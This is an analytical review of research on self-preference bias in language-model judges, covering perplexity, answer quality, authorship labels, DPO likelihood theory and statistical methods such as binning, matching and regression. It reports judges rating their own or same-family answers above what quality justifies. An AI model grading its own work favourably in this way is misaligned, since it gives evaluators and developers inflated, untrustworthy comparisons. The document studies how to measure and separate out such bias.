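GPT-4 chose its own answer in 2,012 pairs and human voters chose it in 1,960, a difference of only 2.3 percentage points. The measured bias is much larger because the measure divides by the small number of pairs in which voters preferred the other answer. If GPT-4's answers were usually better, voters' mistakes could make up a large share of those pairs.

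In a made-up example, GPT-4's answer is truly better in 950 of 1,000 pairs. Human voters pick the worse answer 8% of the time and GPT-4, as judge, 5% of the time, both at random and regardless of who wrote it. Voters then prefer GPT-4's answer in 878 pairs, and GPT-4 agrees with about 95% of those votes. Voters prefer the other answer in 122 pairs, but 76 of those votes are mistakes, so GPT-4 agrees with only about 39% of the 122. The measure is therefore 0.56, even though the judge has no self-preference.

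Real votes on chat answers reflect taste as well as error. GPT-4 may well have been biased, but a value of 0.52 doesn't establish that it was. The same problem can make the measure negative for a weak model, whose answers usually lose. In Wataoka and colleagues' results, Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b also showed clear self-preference, while oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b had negative values.

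Later work addresses this by adding a comparison besides human votes. Mikhailov and colleagues calculate how much more a judge favours a related model than humans do, then subtract the excess calculated the same way for six control judges. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer by a similarly capable model, since a question that is hard to judge should affect both rates. These corrections may matter a great deal. Roytburg and colleagues, cited in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), attribute roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty, particularly on harder questions.

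### Choices sorted by perplexity

To test the familiarity account, Wataoka and colleagues sorted the pairs into bins by the difference in perplexity between answers A and B. In each bin, they compared how often the judge chose answer A with how often humans did. This analysis covered only six of the original eight judges, the small open models.

Four of the six models, Vicuna-13b, Vicuna-7b, Koala-13b and oasst-pythia-12b, favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than humans did. Stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b showed no clear tendency to favour it. The paper's main text includes dolly-v2-12b among the models with the tendency, but a figure caption lists it as an exception. The additional Llama judges also responded to perplexity more than humans did.

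A judge that is more accurate than human voters could produce this pattern without any bias. If probable answers are usually better, its choices will follow perplexity more closely than the votes do. This is an unlikely explanation for the four small models, which were probably less accurate than the voters, because their random errors should have weakened the link with perplexity. The result is therefore good evidence that their choices followed perplexity, or something that varies with it, for reasons that human voters did not share.

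Wataoka and colleagues then asked whether perplexity explains self-preference. They separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that did not, and compared the win rates within each perplexity bin. If a judge favours its own answers only because they are probable, the two rates should be about the same. They report similar rates for every model except dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, and conclude that "the essence of the bias lies in perplexity".

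That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. One figure caption reports "no significant difference" for the other four models, but the text gives no test, interval or number of pairs per bin. If a bin contained 100 pairs with the judge's own answer and the judge picked that answer in 60 of them, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 70%, so a self-preference of several percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Narrowing the interval to three points either side would take about 1,000 such pairs in every bin, whereas GPT-4 had 2,238 in total.

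*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* does give intervals for a similar comparison, though its judges check single outputs against lists of criteria. On programming problems, judges were 1.48 times as likely to overlook a failure in their own output as in an unrelated model's, even within the lowest-perplexity quarter (interval 1.10 to 2.61). In the third perplexity quarter, the interval ran from 0 to 44.

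The comparison within bins also doesn't adjust for quality. If the judge's own answers were worse than other models' answers at the same perplexity, equal win rates would mean the judge was favouring its own. This is plausible for small models that often faced stronger opponents.

Of the six models with perplexity data, only Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b showed much self-preference. Oasst-pythia-12b is especially hard to explain under the familiarity account. It assigned lower perplexity to its own answers on average and favoured low-perplexity answers more than humans did, so the account predicts self-preference, but its measured bias was slightly negative. The flaw in the bias measure might explain this, but if so, the measure is also poor evidence that other judges prefer their own answers.

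GPT-4's bias may have a different cause. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 rewards answers that follow the policies it learned in training. In their example, GPT-4 was asked to list blue items and replied that as a language model it could not see physical objects, then gave a list. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a list straight away. The human voter and GPT-3.5-Turbo preferred the direct answer, while GPT-4 preferred its own. GPT-4 probably also assigned its disclaimer a high probability, so the policy and perplexity explanations would predict the same choice. Other researchers attribute self-preference to self-recognition.

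### Newer judges

Later pairwise studies support the link between choice and likelihood, though it is far from perfect. Zhou and colleagues found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference for an answer and the difference in log perplexity, which therefore accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) studied judges' preference for machine translations over human ones and found that the judge systematically favoured the more probable text.

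The most detailed replication is by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*. They tested four families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, on 194 prompts. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures whether judges favour answers from their family, not whether they favour their own.

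A simple way to measure a judge's bias toward its own family is to compare its support for that family with its support for the others, but the resulting scores mostly reflected answer quality. Across the four families, their correlation with estimated ability was 0.95. Qwen, whose answers were the strongest overall, scored 16.0 percentage points, and Yi, whose answers were the weakest, scored −0.4.

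Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges on the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other judges. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and an average of 42.1% from the others. The bias was 7.6 points in both cases and averaged 6.7 points across all four families.

The judge also assigned higher probabilities to answers from its own family. Their mean log-probability per token was −0.69, compared with −1.38 for answers from other families, so the average token was about twice as probable. The researchers used a regression to predict the judge's support for an answer from variables including estimated quality, length and whether the judge belonged to the same family. When they added the likelihood gap, an increase of one standard deviation in the gap raised the odds of support by about 15% (p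 = 7 × 10⁻⁶).

Without the likelihood gap as a control, belonging to the same family raised the odds by about 35%. Adding it reduced the figure to about 12%, which was still statistically significant, and the regression coefficient for family fell by 61%. For these judges, likelihood predicts choices and overlaps heavily with family preference, but a smaller family effect remains.

Awuni and colleagues caution that the 61% is not the share of family preference caused by likelihood, because a common cause could make text both more probable and more highly rated. They measured likelihood over only the first 400 characters of each answer. If most of an answer lies beyond that point, the measure may miss part of the likelihood gap, and the regression could attribute that part's effect to the family. The judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed.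 Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as draws, so the 6.7-point average leaves out any preference the judges had on them.

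## Confounder, mediator or sign of quality

Several things could explain the 61% drop that Awuni and colleagues found in the family coefficient. Likelihood may produce the preference, it may merely accompany better answers, or the judge may reasonably use it as a clue to which answer is right. An invented example shows how these cases differ.

A judge compares 200 of its own answers with answers by another model. Its own answer is the more probable one in 160 pairs. The judge picks the more probable answer 80% of the time, whoever wrote it.

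| | Pairs | Judge picks its own | Judge picks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer more probable | 160 | 128 | 32 |
| Other answer more probable | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Total | 200 | 136 | 64 |

The judge picks its own answer in 68% of pairs, but authorship has no effect on its choices. The more probable answer wins 80% of the time, whichever model wrote it.

Suppose the two answers in every pair are equally good. Likelihood is then a mediator, because authorship makes the text more probable and the judge favors more probable text. Adjusting for likelihood leaves the direct effect of authorship, which is zero here. The total advantage is still real, because the other model lost 136 to 64 with equally good answers. A researcher studying how the bias arises should therefore adjust for likelihood, while a developer checking whether the judge ranks models fairly should use the unadjusted result.

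An unbiased judge could produce the same table. Suppose that the more probable answer is better in 80% of pairs, whoever wrote it, and that the judge always picks the better answer. The judge's own answers are then better in 136 pairs, so they win 136 times. Quality is now a confounder because it raises both likelihood and votes, while likelihood has no influence on the choice. Adjusting for likelihood again gives an authorship effect of zero, but only because likelihood is a proxy for quality. A researcher who concluded that the judge favours familiar text would be wrong.

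Now suppose that the more probable answer is still better in 80% of pairs, but the judge cannot tell which answer is better and always picks the more probable one. It is right in 160 of the 200 pairs, compared with about 100 if it guessed. This rule is sensible for judging a single pair, but it can distort a ranking. The judge picks its own answer in 160 pairs, though that answer is better in only 136, so its own win rate rises from the deserved 68% to 80%.

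Real judges probably combine these cases, which creates a further problem. Suppose a judge assigns higher likelihood both to its own answers, because they use its habitual phrasing, and to better answers. If another model's answer is as likely as the judge's own, something other than habitual phrasing must have raised its likelihood, and that may be quality. Among equally likely answers, the other model's would then tend to be better, so adjusting for likelihood without a quality baseline can hide self-preference.

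### Quality baselines

Questions whose answers a program can check provide one kind of quality baseline. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions about facts (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, in both orders and with ties allowed.

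To separate justified from unjustified self-preference, the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. They calculated two rates:

- The legitimate rate is the share of the judge's votes for itself in which its own answer was the right one.
- The harmful rate is the share of pairs with a wrong answer from the judge and a right answer from the other model in which the judge still picked its own.

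Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three datasets. They also picked their own answers more often (0.77 to 0.82), and most of these votes were correct. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate rate of 97% and a harmful rate of 86%.

These two figures are compatible because they have different denominators. If a judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 such pairs and it always votes for itself, its legitimate rate is 95% and its harmful rate is 100%. A high legitimate rate may therefore show only that the judge writes good answers. The harmful rate is more informative about bias, but even an unbiased judge can score above zero. A judge that flipped a coin would have a harmful rate of 50%. A judge that made a mistake when solving a problem may also make it when judging, and would then accept the same mistake in any model's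 answer.

Roytburg and colleagues, in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, address this by measuring how the judge votes on the same question when its own answer is absent. They start by defining bias as the judge's average support for its own answers minus the share of pairs in which those answers are better. Let a be that share, h the average probability the judge gives its own answer when it is worse, and l the average when it is better. Then

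bias = (1 − a) × h − a × (1 − l)

The left-hand product is undeserved credit given to the judge's answers, and the right-hand product is merit that the judge missed. By this definition, GPT-4's bias in Wataoka and colleagues' data is 2.3 percentage points rather than 52.

The baseline concerns h, and the procedure is as follows:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer is worse than a reference answer. An answer key decides this where one exists. For some open-ended tasks, three outside models vote.
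2. Find another model whose answer to the same question is also worse than that reference. This answer is the stand-in.
3. Ask the judge to compare the stand-in with the reference.
4. Subtract the judge's support for the stand-in from its support for its own answer.

If the judge gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.60 and the stand-in 0.55, the surplus is 5 points. Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to four earlier studies, including the one by Chen, Wei and colleagues. These are some of the results, in percent and percentage points:

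| Judge and dataset | Support for own worse answer | Surplus over stand-in | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 30.6 | −5.1 | 144 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0 | 19.3 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-27B, MMLU | 43.2 | 0.9 | 123 |
| GPT-4, XSum (news summaries) | 47.2 | −22.8 | 104 |

The final abstract reports that 51% of the earlier findings remain statistically significant, and gives 89.6% as a share of "total self-preference probability mass". According to the paper's conclusion, the other 10.4% is the part above the baseline. The lay summary instead describes 89.6% as the share of reported instances that show no sign of true self-preference, which is hard to reconcile with half of the findings remaining significant.

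The surplus in percentage points is a better guide than the percentage reduction. A judge that chose at random would support its own wrong answer 50% of the time and the stand-in 50% of the time, so the baseline would show a 100% reduction even though the judge had no self-preference. Reductions also exceed 100% when a judge supports the stand-ins more than its own answers, and the 98.8% average on MATH500 includes seven such judges. The surplus was about 20 points for the largest Qwen2.5 model, although on MATH500 that rests on only 20 examples, because strong models make few mistakes.

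The baseline also changes how well a proposed remedy, reasoning before the verdict, seems to work. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges had lower harmful rates when they reasoned first. When Roytburg and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B reason on MATH500, its support for its own wrong answers fell slightly, from 49.7% to 46.6%, but the surplus over the stand-ins rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points. Results for other judges were mixed.

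None of this holds likelihood constant. The stand-in comes from another model, so the judge probably finds its text less probable than its own. The surplus therefore estimates the total effect of authorship, including any part that operates through likelihood. It could also reflect different mistakes in the two answers. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by keeping only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise. Different mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain the whole surplus, but familiarity remains a possible explanation.

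Another kind of baseline keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* uses outside judges for this comparison and finds that self-preference on medical questions persisted after adjustments for position and for how generously each judge scored. It also persisted for seven of eight judges without the scoring rubric. The weakness of this baseline is that outside judges may not share the judge's mistaken beliefs. A judge that is wrong about a drug dose will rank its own answer too high for that reason alone.

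### What preference training does to likelihood

Nearly all judges are chat models, and most chat models go through preference training, which uses pairs of answers that people or other models have labelled as better and worse. This training might lead a model to give better answers higher probability. If so, a judge that favours likelier answers would partly be using what it has learned about quality.

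The relation is less direct than that. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a widely used training method, known as DPO, that links a model's probabilities to a reward, a score for how good an answer is. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the formula for the ideal result:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model (usually the same model before preference training), r is the reward, and β sets how closely training keeps to the reference. Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

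r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for both answers to a question, so it drops out of a comparison. What remains is the implicit reward, which measures how much training has raised or lowered the answer's probability. The difference in raw log-probability mixes this with the reference model's own habits:

ln π(y) − ln π(z) = [ln π_ref(y) − ln π_ref(z)] + [r(y) − r(z)] / β

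Suppose the reference model gives answer y a log-probability of −40 and answer z −30. About 62% of raters prefer y, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.5, and β is 0.1. Ideal training raises y's log-probability relative to z's by 5, from −10 to −5. This shift matches the raters' preference for y, but the trained model is still about 150 times more likely to write z.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often this happens. Their ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the other. On one set of instruction-following data, four chat models with about 7 billion parameters each scored 53% to 54% with length-normalised likelihoods and 40% to 42% with total likelihoods. Preferred answers are usually longer, which lowers their total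 likelihoods. Under ideal training, the formula predicts typical accuracies between 73% and 99%, depending on the model and the measure.

Much of the shortfall comes from the reference model. When the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time its validation loss was lowest. They also prove that the ranking of a pair becomes correct only when the loss on that pair falls to −ln σ(βc), where c is the reference model's log-probability advantage for the worse answer and σ is the logistic function. The loss starts at 0.69. In the example above, c is 10, so the loss has to fall to 0.31. If c were 50, it would have to fall to 0.007.

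These models are old and small, and newer judges may rank answers better. But for models like these, likelihood was a poor sign of quality in chat answers. If such a judge follows its own likelihoods, there is little support for defending it on the grounds that probable answers are usually better.

Later work explains more of the mismatch. The training objectives studied in *ECHO* (2026) depend only on differences between scores, so training can succeed while both answers become less probable. If the better answer's log-probability falls from −30 to −35 and the worse one's from −30 to −45, the implicit reward has still moved in the right direction. *ECHO* treats such falls as routine and harmless in themselves. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) traces some of them to interference, in which training on one pair also changes the probabilities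 of similar answers in other pairs. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the fall to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply, so a likelihood gap between two long answers may depend on a few of their tokens.

The implicit reward is also an imperfect measure of what a model has learned. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found it consistently less accurate than a separately trained, or explicit, reward model. To find out why, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on the same data, starting from the same language models, in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, whereas the implicit reward depends on the probability of each token.

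In one experiment, explicit and implicit models were both trained to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both scored 100% on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, but the implicit models fell to about 2%, far below chance. Training had produced the competition between wordings that Holtzman and colleagues described.

A second experiment shows that the implicit reward can nevertheless rank correct answers above wrong ones when the model fails to generate them. The task was to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit reward ranked correct routes above wrong ones with 99.3% accuracy, but the same models did not generate a single correct route. This is possible because a correct answer can gain probability relative to the reference model and still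 be extremely improbable.

Razin and colleagues also tested a reward model that is prompted with the question of whether an answer is good and scores it by the probability of "Yes". This score is similar to a judge's label probability, and their main conclusions about explicit reward models held for this model too. Training can therefore give a judge a preference that carries over to new wordings, while the likelihoods it assigns to responses still depend on their exact wording.

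This matters for likelihood controls because two equally probable answers can differ in learned preference. In the example, if the reference model had favoured z by 5 instead of 10, training would have made the two answers equally probable. A judge that then picked y might be following what it learned in training, despite the zero likelihood gap. Where both the chat model and its reference are public, a researcher could enter the reference model's gap and the log-ratio as separate variables. The split would only be approximate, because the formula assumes ideal training and most chat models are trained in several stages.

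### Whether self-preference is only familiarity

In its strongest form, the familiarity account holds that judges have no preference for their own answers as such. The argument has four premises:

1. Judges favour their own answers more than quality justifies.
2. A judge's own answers are more probable to it than other models' answers.
3. Judges favour more probable answers, whoever wrote them.
4. Between equally probable answers, authorship makes no difference.

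The stand-in comparisons cast doubt on how much unjustified self-preference there is to explain, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* adds to that doubt. Its judges scored selections made by themselves and by other models, in a design that removed each model's style. They gave their own selections higher scores, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. The paper also treats this result as evidence against familiarity as an explanation, because a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. That assumption is less certain for selections than for text the judge wrote.

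There is good evidence that a judge assigns higher probability to its own answers on average, but the argument depends on this also being true in the pairs where self-preference occurs. If the judge in the 200-pair example had picked its own answer in most of the 40 pairs where the other answer was more probable, likelihood would not have explained those choices, even though the average probabilities of the two models' answers would have been the same.

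The link between probability and votes may come from the judge's beliefs. A model that has learned a wrong date will tend to assign high probability to text that contains it and vote for answers that give it. An answer that gives the same date in unusual wording might win just as easily. The belief would then be a confounder, and a quality baseline would not remove it, because the baseline measures whether an answer is right, not whether the judge believes it.

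The claim that authorship makes no difference at equal likelihood has the most direct evidence against it. For example, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found a ratio of 1.48 for programming problems in the lowest-perplexity quarter, where 1 means no self-preference, but only 1.03 for health questions. The paper also asked judges whether they had written each output. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge correctly recognised as its own, which suggests that self-recognition matters. But a judge may recognise a text as its own because the text is probable, so familiarity could still explain the result. Outputs within the same quarter can also differ in perplexity, so the comparison may not be at exactly equal likelihood.

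*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* provides a clearer counterexample. It reports that scores shift when the stated author changes but the text stays the same, and familiarity with the text cannot explain this shift. Judges can therefore respond to authorship when a label reveals it, but most evaluations hide the authors' names.

Even if all four premises were true, the bias could still be large. The judge in the 200-pair example fits the familiarity account perfectly. If the answers were equally good, a fair judge would give the other model about 100 wins, but this one gives it 64.

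## Comparing choices at equal likelihood

If a judge favours its own answers for reasons other than their likelihood, it should still favour them over another model's equally likely answers. To test this, researchers compare the judge's choices across pairs with the same likelihood gap, meaning the difference in likelihood between the two answers. They can sort pairs into bins by gap, match individual pairs with similar gaps, or fit a regression that estimates how the judge would choose at equal gaps.

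### Binning and matching

Binning uses two sets of answer pairs. In own pairs, one answer comes from the judge, while in comparison pairs, both come from other models. The researcher divides both sets into groups with similar likelihood gaps, then compares, within each group, how often the judge's own answer wins with how often another model's answer wins with a similar likelihood advantage. Wataoka and colleagues compared win rates this way.

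Binning requires no assumption about how choices depend on the gap, but pairs in the same bin can have different gaps. Suppose a bin covers gaps from 0 to 1, and the judge's log-odds of picking an answer equal the gap, whoever wrote it. If the own pairs all have gaps of 0.8 and the comparison pairs all have gaps of 0.2, the judge picks its own answer 69% of the time and the other models' answers 55% of the time. The 14-point difference looks like self-preference, although authorship has no effect. Narrower bins reduce this error but leave fewer pairs in each bin.

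The comparison also requires overlap, meaning that each bin must contain enough pairs of both kinds. A judge usually assigns higher probability to its own answers, so bins where the gap favours the other model may contain very few own pairs. The judge's own answers in those bins may also be unusual, for example because it sampled an unlikely token early on and continued from there into an answer it would rarely give.

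Matching makes the overlap problem explicit because the researcher drops any own pair that has no comparison pair with nearly the same gap, ideally on the same question. With a tolerance of 0.05, an own pair with a gap of 0.42 needs a comparison pair with a gap between 0.37 and 0.47. If only 60 of 200 own pairs have a match, the result applies only to those 60. The other 140 may include most of the pairs in which the judge's own answer has a large advantage.

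Researchers can match on quality in the same way. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, with a set of null pairs as a baseline. Its bias scores range from 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three had scores near zero.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* includes a more closely matched comparison, limited to criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed on the same task. On 209 programming tests, GPT-5 was 5.45 times as likely to overlook its own failure as Claude's (95% interval 3.07 to 12.80). On 8,794 criteria for answers to health questions, the ratio was 1.46. Matching on the failed criterion makes the two mistakes more comparable, but GPT-5 may still have assigned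 a much higher probability to its own text.

### A regression model of the choice

A regression can adjust for several variables at once. If P is the probability that the judge picks answer 1 over answer 2, a suitable logistic model is

ln[P / (1 − P)] = a + b_G G + b_S S + b_L L + b_O O + b_Q Q

The variables are:

- G, the likelihood gap, M(answer 1) − M(answer 2).
- S, authorship, which is 1 if the judge wrote answer 1, −1 if it wrote answer 2 and 0 if it wrote neither.
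- L, the natural logarithm of answer 1's length divided by answer 2's.
- O, order, which is 1 if answer 1 comes first in the prompt and −1 if it comes second.
- Q, the quality of answer 1 minus that of answer 2, according to the quality baseline.

Swapping the numbers of the two answers reverses the sign of every variable, so the constant a should be zero if the numbering is arbitrary. Each of the other coefficients gives the change in log-odds when its variable rises by one and the rest stay the same.

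The coefficient b_S measures the self-preference that remains at equal likelihood, length, position and quality. If the familiarity account is right and the other variables are accurate, b_S should be zero. A value of 0.2 multiplies the odds that the judge picks its own answer by 1.22, which raises a 50% chance to 55% but a 90% chance only to 91.7%. Without G in the model, b_S would also include the part of self-preference that operates through likelihood.

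The coefficient b_G is the change in log-odds when the average token of answer 1 becomes 2.72 times as probable relative to that of answer 2. It doesn't by itself show that probability causes the choice. G is an average per token, so it leaves out any preference for long answers, which b_L captures. Length can matter a lot. In the programming part of *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the self-preference ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of judges' own outputs and 5.32 for the longest.

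The order coefficient b_O measures position bias, and a study with several judges should estimate it separately for each one. Awuni and colleagues calculate that if position alone explained their judges' reversals, Gemma would pick the first answer about 88% of the time and Yi about 63%. These rates correspond to coefficients of 2.0 and 0.5, so a single shared value would fit neither judge.

Dropping the pairs on which a judge reverses its choice is a poor substitute for this term. When Awuni and colleagues dropped them, the measured family preference rose from 6.7 to 21.1 percentage points. They do not treat the higher figure as a correction, because selecting pairs by their outcome changes both which pairs are included and how much each judge contributes. For example, Qwen contributes many more stable pairs than Gemma.

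The quality coefficient b_Q measures how closely the judge's choices follow the baseline. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings of single answers to explain why a model of self-preference needs such a term. Its regression predicts a judge's rating from a human rating and from whether the judge wrote the answer. It also has terms for the judge's overall leniency and its treatment of related models. In a simulated example, the judge's rating is 0.8 times the human rating, plus 0.25 if the answer is its own. If human ratings average 0.30 for the judge's own answers and 0.60 for the others, the judge's ratings average 0.49 for its own and 0.48 for the others. The judge's averages are nearly equal even though it added 0.25 to each of its own answers.

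Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied the regression to 5,364 answers by nine models, which also served as the judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers after adjustment for human ratings, while Llama 3 8B disfavoured its own. The regression had no likelihood term, so these estimates include any effect of familiarity.

The effect of adding a quality term depends on the study's design. In Awuni and colleagues' regressions, controls for quality, style, length, family and task category raised the same-family coefficient only from 0.270 to 0.301. In a smaller set of pairs with human verdicts, adding those verdicts raised it from 0.370 to 0.382. The coefficient was stable partly because judges from all four families compared the same answers, so the answers had the same average quality whether or not the judge belonged to their family. Ordinary self-preference data lack this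 balance, and the quality term matters more there.

### Curves and changing coefficients

The logistic model assumes that each extra unit of likelihood gap changes the log-odds by the same amount. But a judge may respond only to which answer is more probable, picking it, say, 80% of the time whatever the size of the gap. Suppose half the comparison pairs have a gap of 2 and half a gap of −2, while all the own pairs have a gap of 0.5. A logistic model fitted to the comparison pairs has a slope of ln(4)/2, or 0.69, and predicts that the judge will pick its own answer 59% of the time. The actual rate is 80%, so the regression attributes 21 points to authorship that are due to the model assuming the wrong curve.

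Researchers can replace the single gap variable with separate indicators for ranges of the gap, or fit a smooth curve. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked their linear model against a generalized additive model, which estimates curves from the data. But a flexible curve doesn't help if own pairs and comparison pairs occupy different ranges, because there are then no data for estimating how the curve should continue from one range to the other.

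Awuni and colleagues also tested whether the association between likelihood advantage and choice differed inside and outside the judge's family by adding the product of likelihood advantage and family as a term. Its coefficient was 0.010, compared with 0.142 for likelihood advantage itself, so the association was nearly the same in both groups. This supports using one slope for both, though the slope could still change with the size of the likelihood gap.

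Comparing b_S before and after adding the gap can mislead, because logistic coefficients can change even when the added variable is unrelated to authorship. Suppose there are two equally large groups of questions, with own answers equally common in both. Authorship raises the win rate from 20% to 50% in one group and from 50% to 80% in the other, so the odds ratio is 4 within each. With the groups combined, the win rate rises from 35% to 65%, and the odds ratio is 3.45. Controlling for the group therefore raises the coefficient from 1.24 to 1.39.

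Awuni and colleagues mention this property as one reason not to read their 61% drop as a causal share. In the example, the property raises the coefficient, so it would not produce a drop like theirs. Predicted win rates with and without authorship are easier to compare across models than coefficients.

### Language preference beyond perplexity

Zhou and colleagues used nested regressions to test whether low perplexity explains judges' preference for English. They varied the language of the answers rather than their authorship, using options from a multiple-choice test that professional translators had translated into 14 languages. Each pair contained one right option and one wrong one, and the researchers instructed the judge to ignore the language of the answers. They measured preference as the difference between the log-probabilities of choosing each option, and likelihood with the masked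 perplexity described earlier.

The correlations of −0.3 to −0.4 given earlier, between preference and log-perplexity difference, are for the judge M-Prometheus-14B on English and Chinese options. At the same perplexity difference, this judge was more likely to choose an English option when the alternative was Chinese than when it was also English. The alternative's language therefore had an effect on the judge's choice that measured perplexity did not capture.

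To measure the size of this effect, Zhou and colleagues fitted two linear models. If y is the preference for answer 1 and Δ is the log-perplexity difference, the models are

Reduced: y = α_0 + α_1 Δ

Full: y = β_0 + β_1 Δ + Σ_n γ_n I_n

Here I_n is 1 if the pair combines English with language n, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient γ_n moves the line up or down for that language without changing its slope. The measure of interest is the increase in R², the share of variation in preference that a model explains. Low-resource languages such as Yoruba, which have little training text, had the largest increases. The increase for Chinese was much smaller.

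The increase in R² attributes to perplexity any variation that perplexity and language jointly explain. Suppose perplexity alone explains 12% of the variation, language alone 15%, and both together 20%. Adding language to the reduced model then raises R² by only 8 points. A large increase for Yoruba is therefore stronger evidence than a simple association between language and preference would be.

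The researchers also tested whether the language terms improve the model by more than chance, using

F = [(R²_full − R²_reduced) / k] / [(1 − R²_full) / (n − p)]

where k is the number of added terms, n the number of observations and p the number of parameters in the full model. With many observations, this test can detect very small effects. If a single added term raises R² from 0.148 to 0.150 with 10,000 observations, F is about 23.5, which is highly significant even though the term explains only 0.2% of the variation. The increase in R² is thus more informative than F about practical importance.

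The Yoruba result has several possible explanations. Yoruba options probably have much higher perplexity than English ones, so the English–Yoruba pairs may lie where a straight line fits badly, and the language term would then absorb the error. A judge that reads Yoruba poorly might also prefer the English option because it can check it, which would be a comprehension problem rather than a bias against the language.

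Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their perplexities are noisy. This noise could also make the language terms look significant when they are not. It may be worst for low-resource languages, since GPT-4.1 probably merged options with the judge's style less well in Yoruba than in French or Chinese. If so, Yoruba has both the largest apparent effect beyond perplexity and the least reliable perplexities.

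### Self-preference by perplexity quarter

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* more directly compares authorship at similar likelihood. Its judges mark single outputs against criteria such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test, rather than choosing between two outputs. The self-preference ratio is the rate at which a judge overlooks failures in its own outputs, divided by the average rate for models from unrelated families.

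The perplexity analysis covers the nine judges with open weights. For each judge, the researchers divided the outputs of all twelve models into quarters by their perplexity under that judge, then calculated the ratio within each quarter. IFEval tests whether outputs follow simple instructions, LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and HealthBench contains medical conversations. The table gives the ratios with 95% intervals:

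| Dataset | Lowest perplexity | Third quarter | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03) | 3.00 (0.00 to 7.05) | 1.51 (0.00 to 5.49) |
| HealthBench | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.50) | 0.17 (0.00 to 0.40) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61) | 17.63 (0.00 to 44.17) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |

The comparison is useful only in the lowest quarter, because judges' own outputs rarely fall into the upper ones. The true ratio may be above zero even where the interval is 0.00 to 0.00, because the intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed verdicts and recalculates the ratio. If a quarter contains five failures in a judge's own outputs and the judge noticed all five, every new sample also gives zero. An exact 95% interval for the rate of missed failures would extend to about 52%.

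In the lowest quarter, only the LiveCodeBench ratio is far enough above 1 to be clear evidence against the familiarity account. The HealthBench ratio is barely above 1, though it may be too low because the reference verdicts there came from a panel that included every judge's family. When the researchers removed GPT-oss-120B's family from the panel, that judge's overall ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26, but most other judges' ratios barely changed.

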